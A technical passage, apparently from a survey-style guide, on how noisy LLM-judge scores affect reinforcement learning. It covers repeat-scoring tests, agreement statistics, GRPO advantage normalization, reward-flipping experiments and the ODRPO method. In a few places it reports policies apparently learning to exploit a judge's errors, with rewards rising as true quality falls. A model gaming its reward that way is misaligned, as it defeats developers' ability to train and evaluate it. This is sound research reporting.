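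In training, the judge usually scores each attempt only once. A single score in this group has a variance of 2.17 + 1.5 = 3.67, of which 41% is noise. Attempt B ranks first in the second scoring and ties for last in the third, so its advantage would depend heavily on which scoring is used.

Four attempts at one task are too few for a reliable estimate, and the estimated signal can even be negative. The developer should therefore average the signal and the noise over many tasks before dividing. The ratio applies only to the policy that made the attempts. If its attempts become more alike during training, the signal shrinks while the noise may stay the same.

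### How often one judge changes its ranking

*ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) tested a judge by having it score the same responses repeatedly, before proposing a training method that tolerates noisy scores. A model with 7 billion weights wrote 8 responses to each of 1,000 varied instructions. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct then scored each response 16 times on a scale of 1 to 10, giving 128,000 scores. The judge ran at a temperature of 1, so it picked each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

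They summarized the results with Kendall's $W$, which measures how well several rankings of the same items agree. For $m$ scorings of $n$ responses, with no ties:

$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(S_i - \bar S)^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

Here $S_i$ is the sum of the ranks that response $i$ received, and $\bar S$ is the average of these sums. If every scoring produces the same ranking, the sums are as far apart as possible and $W$ is 1. If the rankings are unrelated, $W$ is close to 0.

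The median over the 1,000 instructions was 0.614, and many values were much lower. That median corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between two scorings of the same 8 responses. The judge in the worked example is roughly as noisy. Signal makes up 59% of the variance of its single scores, so the expected correlation between two scorings is also 0.59.

Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training needs a $W$ of at least 0.9, but they did not test this threshold. A low $W$ also doesn't prove that a judge is erratic, because even a little noise will reorder the 8 responses if they are all about equally good. The repeat-scoring ratio has the same limitation, but the developer can look at its two parts to see whether the noise is large or the signal is small.

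Both problems occurred in the raw scores. For some responses, the standard deviation of the repeated scores reached about 4.5, which is close to the maximum possible on a 10-point scale. The maximum occurs when the judge splits its scores between the two ends of the scale. The mean scores depended mostly on the instruction and much less on the response, so most of their variation did not help compare attempts at the same task.

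### Why temperature zero is not enough

Setting the judge's temperature to zero should make it repeat its scores exactly, because it then always picks the most likely token. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* on travel plans for groups whose members wanted different things.

They started with 60 plans of low, medium or high quality, for groups of 2, 3, 5 or 8 travelers. Each judge scored every plan 5 times without changes and also scored 55 rewritten versions. The rewrites changed the order, formatting or wording but were meant to preserve the itinerary, its quality and how well it served each traveler. These are the variances of the scores at temperature zero for groups of 8:

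| Judge | Plan quality | Exact repeats | Rewrites | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Medium | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.87 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | High | 0.19 | 0.46 | 2.43 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Medium | 0.00 | 1.67 | Infinite |
| Gemini-3-Flash | High | 0.00 | 1.46 | Infinite |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Medium | 1.31 | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | High | 0.49 | 1.22 | 2.49 |
| All three | Medium and high | 0.42 | 1.10 | 2.64 |

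Two of the three judges gave different scores to identical text even at temperature zero. This can happen because a server processes a request alongside different requests each time, which changes the rounding in its calculations and sometimes changes which token is most likely.

Gemini-3-Flash always gave the same score when it judged an identical plan again, but rewriting a plan changed its scores more than it changed the other judges' scores. In one case, discussing the same three travelers in a different order raised the plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave five orderings of that plan scores ranging from 3.5 to 8.3. An agent almost never words two attempts identically, so this sensitivity can affect training even if the judge always gives identical text the same score. Running the judge at temperature zero can also make a random error permanent, because a phrase that happens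 to raise the score will raise it every time.

The variance across rewrites includes the noise from exact repeats, so the ratio of 1.01 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on medium plans means that rewriting added almost nothing to an already noisy judge. For all three judges together, rewriting added about 0.68 to the variance of 0.42 from exact repeats. On low-quality plans the ratio was only 1.80, probably because scores were already near the bottom of the scale, with little room to vary.

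Some of the added variance may be legitimate, because a language model produced many of the rewrites and a careful reader might find one version clearer than another. The test also used plans from only five travel requests. It is still a useful addition to exact repeats. A developer can have the judge score several faithful rewrites of each attempt and count the variation in their scores as noise.

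A judge's verdict can also change with the wording of its instructions. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges decide whether an answer met a criterion under three versions of the instructions. One version required direct evidence in the answer, one accepted reasonable indirect support, and one added no rule about evidence. They then counted how often all three versions led to the same verdict. This test can reveal criteria that don't make clear what evidence is required, a problem that repeating a single prompt may miss.

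### Judges that give nearly everything the same score

A judge that gives every attempt a 7 is perfectly consistent but useless, because its scores don't distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Adding its score to the outcome reward raises every reward and the group's average by 7, so the advantages don't change. If every attempt in a group fails, the advantages are still zero.

Zhang and colleagues use two measures to detect this fault. The tie rate is the share of pairs of attempts in a group that get the same reward, averaged over groups. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which all attempts get the same reward. For example, if six of eight attempts get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, so the tie rate for that group is 53.6%. The group isn't uniform, because not all the rewards are the same.

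They calculated both rates while training small models to answer medical and scientific questions. The judge checked each answer against a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. These are some of the results:

| Policy, judge and subject | How the judge worked | Tied pairs | Uniform groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | Explanation, then verdict | 34.8% | 6.2% |
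| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | Verdict only | 69.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | Explanation, then verdict | 30.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | Verdict only | 30.4% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, science | One criterion per call | 26.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, science | All criteria in one call | 63.6% | 33.8% |

Leaving out the explanation doubled the tie rate for one policy but made no difference for the other, even though the judge and the subject were the same. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge able to tell one model's answers apart will be able to do so for another model.

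A tie isn't always an error, since two attempts can be equally good. Where outcomes are available, checking how often the judge gives a successful attempt and a failed one the same score is more revealing. A high uniformity rate also doesn't guarantee worse training. The Qwen3-1.7B policy trained on verdicts alone had 38.8% uniform groups, but it scored about the same on both medical tests as the one trained on verdicts with explanations.

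### Disagreement between judges

Repeat scoring measures how much a single judge's scores vary. Judges can disagree with each other even if each one is consistent. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement between judges in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, using a long report on 25 topics in which they had planted false claims and misleading citations. For each of 624 claim-source pairs, a judge decided whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

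Six judges from three companies labeled the pairs and disagreed on 378 of the 1,248 decisions (30%). Only one judge dissented in 44% of those cases, and the judges split evenly in 12%. Many of the disagreements about relevance involved a source that covered the right topic but contradicted the claim. The instructions didn't fully separate relevance from support, so the judges could reasonably interpret the instructions differently. Repeating the same call to one judge many times might not reveal this kind of problem.

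Raw agreement can be misleading when most verdicts are the same. If two judges each pass 90% of the work at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two random judges would have a kappa of 0. Among the six labeling judges, the average kappa for a pair was 0.62 on relevance and 0.67 on support. Some of the disagreement comes from each judge's own noise rather than from differences in standards.

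A person then settled the disputed cases. The individual judges matched the person's decision in 38% to 85% of the disputes about relevance and 43% to 67% of those about support. These figures understate the judges' overall accuracy because they cover only the hardest cases.

Leung and colleagues also compared eight judges with the final labels. On relevance, GPT-5-mini had the highest F1 score, 0.908, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 14 times as much per decision, had the lowest, 0.700. Support scores ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, with differences within the margin of error. Judges with similar F1 scores differed in how often they accepted bad citations or rejected good ones, so training with a lenient judge would reinforce different mistakes than training with a strict one.

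A judge that gives every source the same verdict can still have a high F1 score. Because 79.3% of the sources were relevant, a judge that passed every source would have an F1 score of about 0.885 on relevance, higher than six of the eight real judges. Its kappa would be 0, while theirs ranged from 0.32 to 0.64. A developer who chose a judge by F1 alone could pick one that provides no signal.

Inconsistency can be a reason to avoid judges altogether. Su, Guo and colleagues (*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, 2026) trained agents to write peer reviews of scientific papers and replies to those reviews. They did not use judges for the reward because criticism is subjective, and different models or prompts often give inconsistent rewards. They also cite judges' high variance and positional bias, a tendency to favor a text because of where it appears in the prompt.

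Their reward instead combines automatic checks of format, tool use and citations with a trained model's comparison of the agent's output to a review written by a person. The checks are repeatable, but some soon stopped distinguishing between attempts. The tool-use reward, for example, reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 updates and stayed there. The success of the trained agents doesn't show that a judge would have done worse. The reward also depends on how closely the output resembles one person's review, and reviewers of the same paper often disagree.

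### Consistency and accuracy

The signal in a repeat-scoring test includes any difference that the judge scores consistently, whether or not it concerns quality. A judge that always prefers longer answers can therefore have a high signal-to-noise ratio. Chen and colleagues separate reliability, which the ratio measures, from agreement with human experts. Experts can't review the work again after every change to a prompt, so the researchers use the ratio as a first test and bring in experts afterward.

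They apply this test when choosing the judge model, its prompt, how much it reasons and how many criteria it checks per call. They reject any configuration in which the differences between answers' scores are mostly noise, but they don't try to maximize the ratio. They report that the ratio helped predict whether a reward would rise during training, which makes it useful for finding judges whose scores are too noisy to train on. However, a rising reward doesn't prove that the policy is better, since the reward also rises when the policy learns to exploit the judge.

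Zhang and colleagues' results show that a judge's consistency, accuracy and usefulness in training can differ. They compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, using the majority verdict or average rating of three stronger models as the reference. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings. Yet policies trained on its ratings scored higher than those trained on its verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings produced fewer ties.

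Across both judges, ratings were also more repeatable than true-or-false answers in seven of eight settings, but the measure favors ratings. A 6 followed by an 8 counts as 80% agreement, while a true followed by a false counts as none. Giving a verdict without an explanation was the most repeatable method, so a developer who selected judges for repeatability alone would have chosen it, but it produced the best-trained policy in only three of 16 comparisons.

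### Steps within one attempt

Most of these measurements concern complete responses, so they don't establish how noisy a judge's scores are for successive steps of an agent's work. The citation decisions are closer to step scores, and Leung and colleagues compare each one to a step reward. But a citation judge reads one claim and one source, while a step judge may have to read 100,000 tokens of history. AgentProcessBench tests whether a step judge is right, but not whether it gives the same scores when run again.

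Step scores could have a lower signal-to-noise ratio than scores for whole attempts, even if the judge is no noisier, because steps often differ less in quality. Suppose the noise variance is 1.5, as in the worked example, but the true scores of the candidate next steps have a standard deviation of only 0.5. The ratio of true-score variance to noise variance is then 0.25/1.5, or 0.17, compared with 1.44 for whole attempts. At a routine step, where every likely action works equally well, the judge's scores differ only because of noise.

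When a judge scores all the steps of an attempt in one call, the errors in its scores may be correlated. For example, if it gives three steps 6, 7 and 4 in one call and 8, 9 and 6 in the next, every score has risen by 2 but the differences between the steps are the same. This shift is harmless if the algorithm compares steps only within the attempt. If it compares them with steps from other attempts, the whole attempt gains or loses credit by chance. A developer can measure this by scoring complete attempts repeatedly and checking how much of the variation is shared by all the steps.

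A step's position in the call may also affect its score. When Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B check all the criteria of a rubric in one call, it passed more of them than when it checked them separately, and the increase was larger for early and middle criteria than for those near the end. GPT-OSS-20B showed much smaller changes. If a judge treated steps the same way, early steps would earn extra reward just for coming early. Scoring a sample of steps both separately and together, with the same history available, would reveal this bias. Repeating identical calls would not, because the bias would be present every time.

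The developer can directly measure the noise in a judge that compares candidate next steps by scoring each candidate several times. With 50 histories from different points in real attempts, 5 next steps sampled from each, and 4 scores per candidate, this takes 1,000 judge calls. Reporting the results separately for early and late histories would also show whether the judge becomes less consistent as the history grows.

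## How inconsistent scores affect training

A judge's errors affect the policy only through the advantages, so the harm they do can vary greatly depending on how the training algorithm adds up, compares and rescales the judge's scores.

### How noise adds up over an attempt

Suppose a judge scores each of the coding agent's 40 steps from 0 to 1, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the noise is $0.2\sqrt{40}$, or about 1.26, in the sum of the scores and $0.2/\sqrt{40}$, or about 0.03, in their average. If a single error shifts all 40 scores together, which can happen when the judge scores the whole attempt in one call, the standard deviation is 8 in the sum and still 0.2 in the average.

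Real errors are likely to fall between these extremes. If any two errors in an attempt have a correlation of $c$, and each has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the noise in the sum over $T$ steps is:

$$\sigma\sqrt{T + T(T-1)\,c}$$

Even a small correlation matters. The last two columns below give the chance that a failed attempt outranks a successful one when the algorithm adds the judge's total or average score to an outcome reward of 0 or 1. The assumptions are that the steps of both attempts are equally good and that the errors are normally distributed.

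| Errors within an attempt | Noise in the sum | Noise in the average | Wrong order, using the sum | Wrong order, using the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.26 | 0.03 | 29% | 0% |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 2.80 | 0.07 | 40% | 0% |
| Identical | 8.00 | 0.20 | 46% | 0.02% |

Averaging protects the outcome reward, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling attempts apart. If one decisive step raises its score by 1, the average rises by only 0.025, less than its noise of 0.03. Summing the scores gives the same signal-to-noise ratio.

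Many algorithms credit each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. If the scores' errors are independent, the noise in this credit is 1.26 at the first step and 0.2 at the last. A discount of 0.95 per step reduces the first step's noise to 0.64. SLATE credits each step with only its own score, so the noise is 0.2 at every step.

### What the group average removes

Let the judge's score for attempt $i$ be $q_i + b + e_i$, where $q_i$ is the true quality, $b$ is an error common to the whole group, and $e_i$ is an error in that attempt alone. Subtracting the group's average gives:

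$$(q_i - \bar q) + (e_i - \bar e)$$

The common error $b$, such as scores that are too high for every attempt at one task, disappears, but the errors $e_i$ remain, including any error that shifts the scores of all the steps in one attempt together.

The subtraction may not cancel a judge's leniency when attempts differ in length. Suppose the judge scores every step 0.1 too high and the algorithm adds up the scores. A 40-step attempt then gets one point more than a 30-step attempt, which is as much as it would get for solving the task, so training favors longer attempts. Averaging the scores within each attempt instead of adding them removes this error.

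Zheng and colleagues, who tested judges on travel plans, calculate how often the remaining noise reverses an advantage. For an attempt whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group's average, the chance that the advantage has the correct sign is:

$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{\text{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

SNR is the variance in true quality divided by the variance of the noise, $G$ is the group size, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. The formula assumes independent, normally distributed errors. In the earlier example of a judge scoring whole attempts, the SNR was 1.44, so the sign is correct 90% of the time in a group of 8. For candidate next steps, which differed less in quality, the SNR was 0.17, so the sign is correct only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

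An inaccurate score for one attempt also changes the other attempts' advantages. Patel and colleagues warn that one noisy score can distort the average and standard deviation that GRPO uses for the whole group. Suppose four attempts deserve a 4 and four deserve a 6, which would give them advantages of −1 and +1. If the judge mistakenly gives one of the weaker attempts a 10, its advantage becomes +2.29, while the other three weaker attempts get −0.94 and the four stronger ones get only +0.13.

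### How division turns small noise into a full-sized update

Judge noise matters most when success is rare. If all 8 attempts at a task fail, the outcome rewards alone produce no update. Suppose the developer adds the average of each attempt's 40 step scores, with a noise of only 0.03, and the attempts are in fact equally good. The scores might be:

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
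| Judge's average score | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Advantage with division | +0.85 | −1.28 | 0 | +1.28 | −0.43 | −1.71 | +0.43 | +0.85 |
| Advantage without division | +0.02 | −0.03 | 0 | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

The standard deviation of these scores is 0.023, and dividing by it makes the advantages about 43 times as large. They are then as large as those in a group with four successes and four failures, where every advantage is +1 or −1. If the noise were a hundred times smaller, the advantages would be almost the same.

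These updates point in random directions, so they average out over many groups, but they can still outweigh the useful ones. At a success rate of 1.5%, 89% of groups contain no success. If the judge can't tell the failed attempts apart, those groups also account for 89% of the total squared advantage, a rough measure of how strongly they move the weights. DAPO's filter no longer removes these groups, because their rewards are no longer identical. Filtering on outcome rewards alone would remove them, but it would also discard the groups in which a judge could be most useful.

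This can also happen when the agent often succeeds. If an algorithm compares candidate next steps and only 4 of 40 steps are critical, the other 36 comparisons contain only noise, and division gives each the same weight as a critical one.

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the 1.5% example, this reduces the all-failed groups' share of the total squared advantage from 89% to about 6%. The judge's weight also scales the advantages in these groups, whereas dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it out.

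Dropping the division doesn't improve the signal-to-noise ratio within a group, so if the judge correctly finds that one failed attempt got 0.05 closer to a solution, that difference has little effect either. The scale of the scores also becomes important, because judge scores from 1 to 10 with a noise of 1.2 would overwhelm an outcome reward of 0 or 1.

The optimizer can also undo part of the benefit. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) point out that a smaller gradient doesn't necessarily produce a proportionally smaller update, because the common optimizer Adam rescales gradients by their recent size. If nearly every group in a run fails, Adam can therefore enlarge the noise again.

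### False positives, false negatives and $J$

For a judge that gives only a pass or a fail, two error rates describe the noise. The false-positive rate $f_+$ is the share of incorrect attempts that the judge passes, and the false-negative rate $f_-$ is the share of correct attempts that it fails. If the errors depend only on whether the attempt is correct, the average score is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] = f_+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = (1 - f_-) - f_+$$

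Here $r^*$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one, and $J$ is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate (Youden's index). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of unreliable rewards, explains that subtracting the group average removes $f_+$, and $J$ scales the remaining signal. A judge that passes 90% of correct attempts and 30% of incorrect ones has a $J$ of 0.6, so the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its proper size. This scaling is exact only when there is no division by the standard deviation.

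$J$ doesn't capture the whole cost, because false positives also add variance. Let $s$ be the agent's success rate and $q = f_+ + Js$ the share of attempts that the judge passes. If most of the noise in the update comes from routine steps, the number of attempts needed to match a perfect judge's signal-to-noise ratio rises by a factor of:

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{J^2\,s(1-s)}$$

A false-positive rate that seems tolerable on easy tasks can be far too high for hard ones. With the judge above, the factor is 3.7 for an agent that succeeds 25% of the time and about 40 for one that succeeds 1.5% of the time. In the second case, only about 4% of the attempts the judge passes are correct.

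Accuracy is a poor substitute for $J$. On tasks with a 1.5% success rate, a judge that marks every attempt as a failure is right 98.5% of the time, but its $J$ is zero.

### The prediction of "Rate or Fate?"

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether such errors merely slow learning or change where it ends up. They treat each task as a choice among a few typical solutions, some correct and some incorrect, and follow the average effect of many small GRPO updates. In the simplest version, with one correct and one incorrect solution, the success rate changes as:

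$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\,\big[s(1-s)\big]^2$$

The constant $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction:

- If $J$ is above zero, the success rate rises toward 100%.
- If $J$ is zero, there is no average change and the policy drifts at random.
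- If $J$ is below zero, incorrect solutions become more common until the success rate falls to zero.

In this model, a judge with any positive $J$ leads to the same final result as a perfect one, but more slowly. Rad and colleagues estimate that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of updates required, which is too low near the end of training. With false-positive and false-negative rates of 25% each ($J = 0.5$), their equation implies that raising the success rate from 50% to 90% takes 2.4 times as many updates as with a perfect judge, and raising it to 99% takes 4.9 times as many.

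The prediction also depends on training without a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty, training settles where the effect of the reward balances that of the penalty, and a lower $J$ weakens the reward's effect. Rad and colleagues derive this balance point, and El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that noise makes the final success rate strictly lower. In their formula, with a penalty weight of 1 and a model that starts at 20%, the success rate settles at about 68% with perfect rewards and 46% with the judge whose $J$ is 0.6, and longer training would not close this gap.

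### The coding experiment

Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. Unit tests determined whether each program was correct, and the researchers then flipped the results at random, separately for each attempt. They used groups of 8, no penalty for moving away from the original model, and five training runs per setting. After two passes through the problems, the results on 594 other problems were:

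| $J$ | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved | Change from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning changed close to $J = 0$, as predicted. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ was surprisingly severe for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer responses, and that $J$ fell further because responses over the length limit got a reward of zero. The noisy runs were still behind when the experiment ended after 1,410 updates, so it doesn't show that noisy training eventually catches up.

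At the same $J$ of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues relate this to the late stage of training in their theory, but the theory predicts the opposite for that stage, because the remaining errors disappear faster without false negatives. The early stage explains the result better. When only about 13% of attempts are correct, a judge with many false positives passes most of the group, so its scores have a larger standard deviation than those of a judge with only false negatives, which makes the average update smaller. In the equation, learning at that point is 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives. With real groups of 8, the advantage is closer to 1.25 times because many groups would contain no passes.

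### Conflicting results on random errors

Other experiments seem to disagree about how much random error a policy can tolerate. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards on a random share of the questions. With 40% of questions reversed, its MATH-500 score still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, training failed. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions reversed, even though $J$ was still 0.4.

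Plesner and colleagues found that even 10% can be costly, depending on which results are reversed together. They trained two models on short Python problems, each with three tests, in groups of 16 attempts. These are the best average test scores on 90 other problems, out of 100:

| What the researchers reversed, with a probability of 10% | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0 | 90.5 |
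| Every result in a group | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test's results throughout a group | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| Every result of an individual attempt | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| Individual test results | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Errors in individual attempts or tests lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while errors shared by the group lowered it by 0.5 to 1.4. The exact differences are uncertain because several of these settings had only one or two training runs, but the pattern was the same for both models.

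With Qwen3 8B, Plesner and colleagues also varied how often they reversed whole groups. Late in training, the average drop was 0.6 points at a rate of 20%, 2.0 at 30% and 8.4 at 40%. At 20%, the uncertainty range includes drops of up to 2.9 points.

### Why shared errors did less harm

Reversing every result in a group turns each reward $r$ into $1-r$, which reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is:

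$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At 10%, nine groups push the policy in the right direction for every one that pushes it the wrong way, leaving 80% of the signal. Lv and colleagues' 40% leaves 20%, which is weak but still points the right way. (Clipping and penalties for badly formatted answers make the relationship less exact.)

Independent errors at the same rate also have a $J$ of 0.8, so $J$ can't explain why they did more harm. A likely reason is their effect on groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail. If all 16 attempts are correct and the judge reverses the whole group, the rewards change from all 1 to all 0, and the advantages remain zero. If the judge instead makes independent errors at a rate of 10%, there is an 81% chance that it marks at least one correct attempt as a failure. If it marks exactly one, that attempt gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get +0.26. Groups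 in which every attempt succeeds become common as the policy improves, so this noise can grow during training.

Lv and colleagues, by contrast, expected that errors in individual answers would only slow training, with little effect on final performance, so they reversed the scores for whole questions. They also used PPO with a critic, not GRPO, so their training had no group standard deviation to amplify such errors.

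Errors with the same $J$ can also add different amounts of noise. For example, a judge might be so lenient with 10% of groups that it passes every incorrect attempt and, independently, so strict with 10% that it fails every correct one. If only one of these happens in a group, every attempt gets the same score and the group provides no signal. Overall, the judge preserves 81% of comparisons, erases 18% and reverses 1%. The average signal is 80%, the same as when 10% of groups are reversed, but the added variance is half as large.

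### What the policy already knows

The other main reason results disagree is the choice of model. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using phrases such as "First I need to". Its score on MATH-500 still peaked at 70.2%. They conclude that the model had learned to reason before this training, and that the reward only had to bring out existing habits. If so, a small drop in performance from reversed rewards is weak evidence that the model was still learning from them which answers were right.

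Gupta and Joshi cite a more extreme case, in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that Llama and OLMo models did not show similar gains. One explanation is that the Qwen model's training data included the test problems. It completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly written problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

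This doesn't fully explain the collapse of Llama-3.1-8B. When Plesner and colleagues trained the same model on code, its best score fell only from 65.8 to 65.1 with 10% of groups reversed, and to 64.3 with 20% reversed. Each result comes from a single training run, and the final scores were well below the best ones even with correct rewards. A model's tolerance for noise evidently also depends on the task and the training setup.

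The effect of inconsistent scores can depend heavily on the setup. El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments used independent errors, a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the original model. Gupta and Joshi report losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. The experiments also left out the clipping that normally limits each update, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

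### From random errors to real judges and agents

Real judges make systematic errors. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a judge that predicted their results, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Both judges passed more than 90% of correct work, but the smaller one also passed more incorrect work, and its rewards kept rising after the policy's true score had begun to fall. The policy may have been learning to trigger the judge's errors, which it couldn't do if they were random.

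Lv and colleagues found a similar drop with trained reward models on open-ended requests. A policy trained with a 75% accurate reward model did almost as well as one trained with an 85% accurate model, but a 65% accurate model led to clearly worse results. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges that were 81% accurate or less left a policy worse than it was before training. A judge that is much better than chance can still make a policy worse if its errors favor the wrong kind of answer.

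All of these experiments trained models on single responses, such as a mathematical solution or a short program. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of judge errors on agent tasks. A step judge might have a positive $J$ overall but a negative one for some kinds of step. For example, a coding agent often has to run a failing test to reproduce a bug. If the judge usually penalizes the error message and rewards edits made without any test, training will discourage the agent from reproducing bugs, even if the judge is accurate on other steps. A developer who has correct labels for a sample of steps should therefore calculate $J$ separately for each common kind of step.

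## Making judge scores more consistent

A developer can change how training uses inconsistent scores or get better scores from the judge. Changing how training uses the scores needs almost no extra resources, although correcting for known error rates requires a set of labeled examples. Getting better scores requires extra models or more judge calls.

### Breaking a score into thresholds

Patel and colleagues, whose repeat-scoring test found that a judge often reorders the same 8 responses, leave the scores alone and change the advantage. Their method, ODRPO, turns a score from 1 to 10 into ten pass-or-fail results: at least 1, at least 2, and so on. It calculates an advantage at each threshold and adds them up:

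$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k\,\frac{r_i^{(k)} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $r_i^{(k)}$ is 1 if attempt $i$ scored at least $k$ and 0 otherwise, $\mu_k$ is the share of the group that did, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of these results. A threshold that every attempt passes or fails contributes nothing. The weights $w_k$ can all be 1. In the version with the best average results, they are:

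$$w_k = \sqrt{k}\,\left(0.1 + 4\mu_k(1-\mu_k)\,e^{-\max(M-k,\,0)/2}\right)$$

$M$ is the group's median score. These weights favor thresholds that about half the attempts pass and reduce the influence of thresholds below the median.

The aim is to limit the effect of a wrong score to the thresholds it crosses. In the earlier example, four attempts deserve a 4 and four deserve a 6, but the judge gives one of the weaker attempts a 10. All 8 attempts pass thresholds 1 to 4, so those thresholds have no effect. Five attempts pass thresholds 5 and 6, where a pass is worth +0.775 and a failure −1.291. Only the attempt wrongly given a 10 passes thresholds 7 to 10, where a pass is worth +2.646 and a failure −0.378. With equal weights, each of the stronger attempts gets 2 × 0.775 − 4 × 0.378, or about +0.04, while the attempt wrongly given a 10 gets +12.1.

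The table compares this case with one in which the judge instead gives a stronger attempt a 1. Each group's advantages have a standard deviation of 1 so that the methods are comparable.

| Method | Mistaken 10 | Other weak attempts | Strong attempts | Mistaken 1 | Weak attempts | Other strong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.29 | −0.94 | +0.13 | −2.14 | −0.24 | +1.03 |
| ODRPO, equal weights | +2.44 | −0.82 | +0.01 | −2.33 | −0.10 | +0.91 |
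| ODRPO, median-based weights | +2.35 | −0.90 | +0.09 | −1.59 | −0.51 | +1.21 |

ODRPO doesn't limit the effect of the mistaken 10. An attempt that is the only one to pass a threshold gets a large advantage at that threshold, and the attempt with the mistaken 10 is the only one to pass four of them. The median-based weights do limit the effect of a mistaken low score, because they give less weight to the low thresholds.

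The method still improved most results. Patel and colleagues trained two models on general instructions, using either GRPO or MaxRL, a relative of GRPO that divides by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation. These are the scores, in percent, before and after adding ODRPO with median-based weights:

| Policy and base method | Factual grounding | AlpacaEval | Instruction following |
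|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 19.0 → 20.0 | 56.9 → 58.1 | 64.8 → 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MaxRL | 14.2 → 16.3 | 53.2 → 57.2 | 66.1 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 12.2 → 13.0 | 55.3 → 56.4 | 65.2 → 65.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MaxRL | 11.7 → 13.3 | 55.3 → 56.0 | 64.3 → 66.4 |

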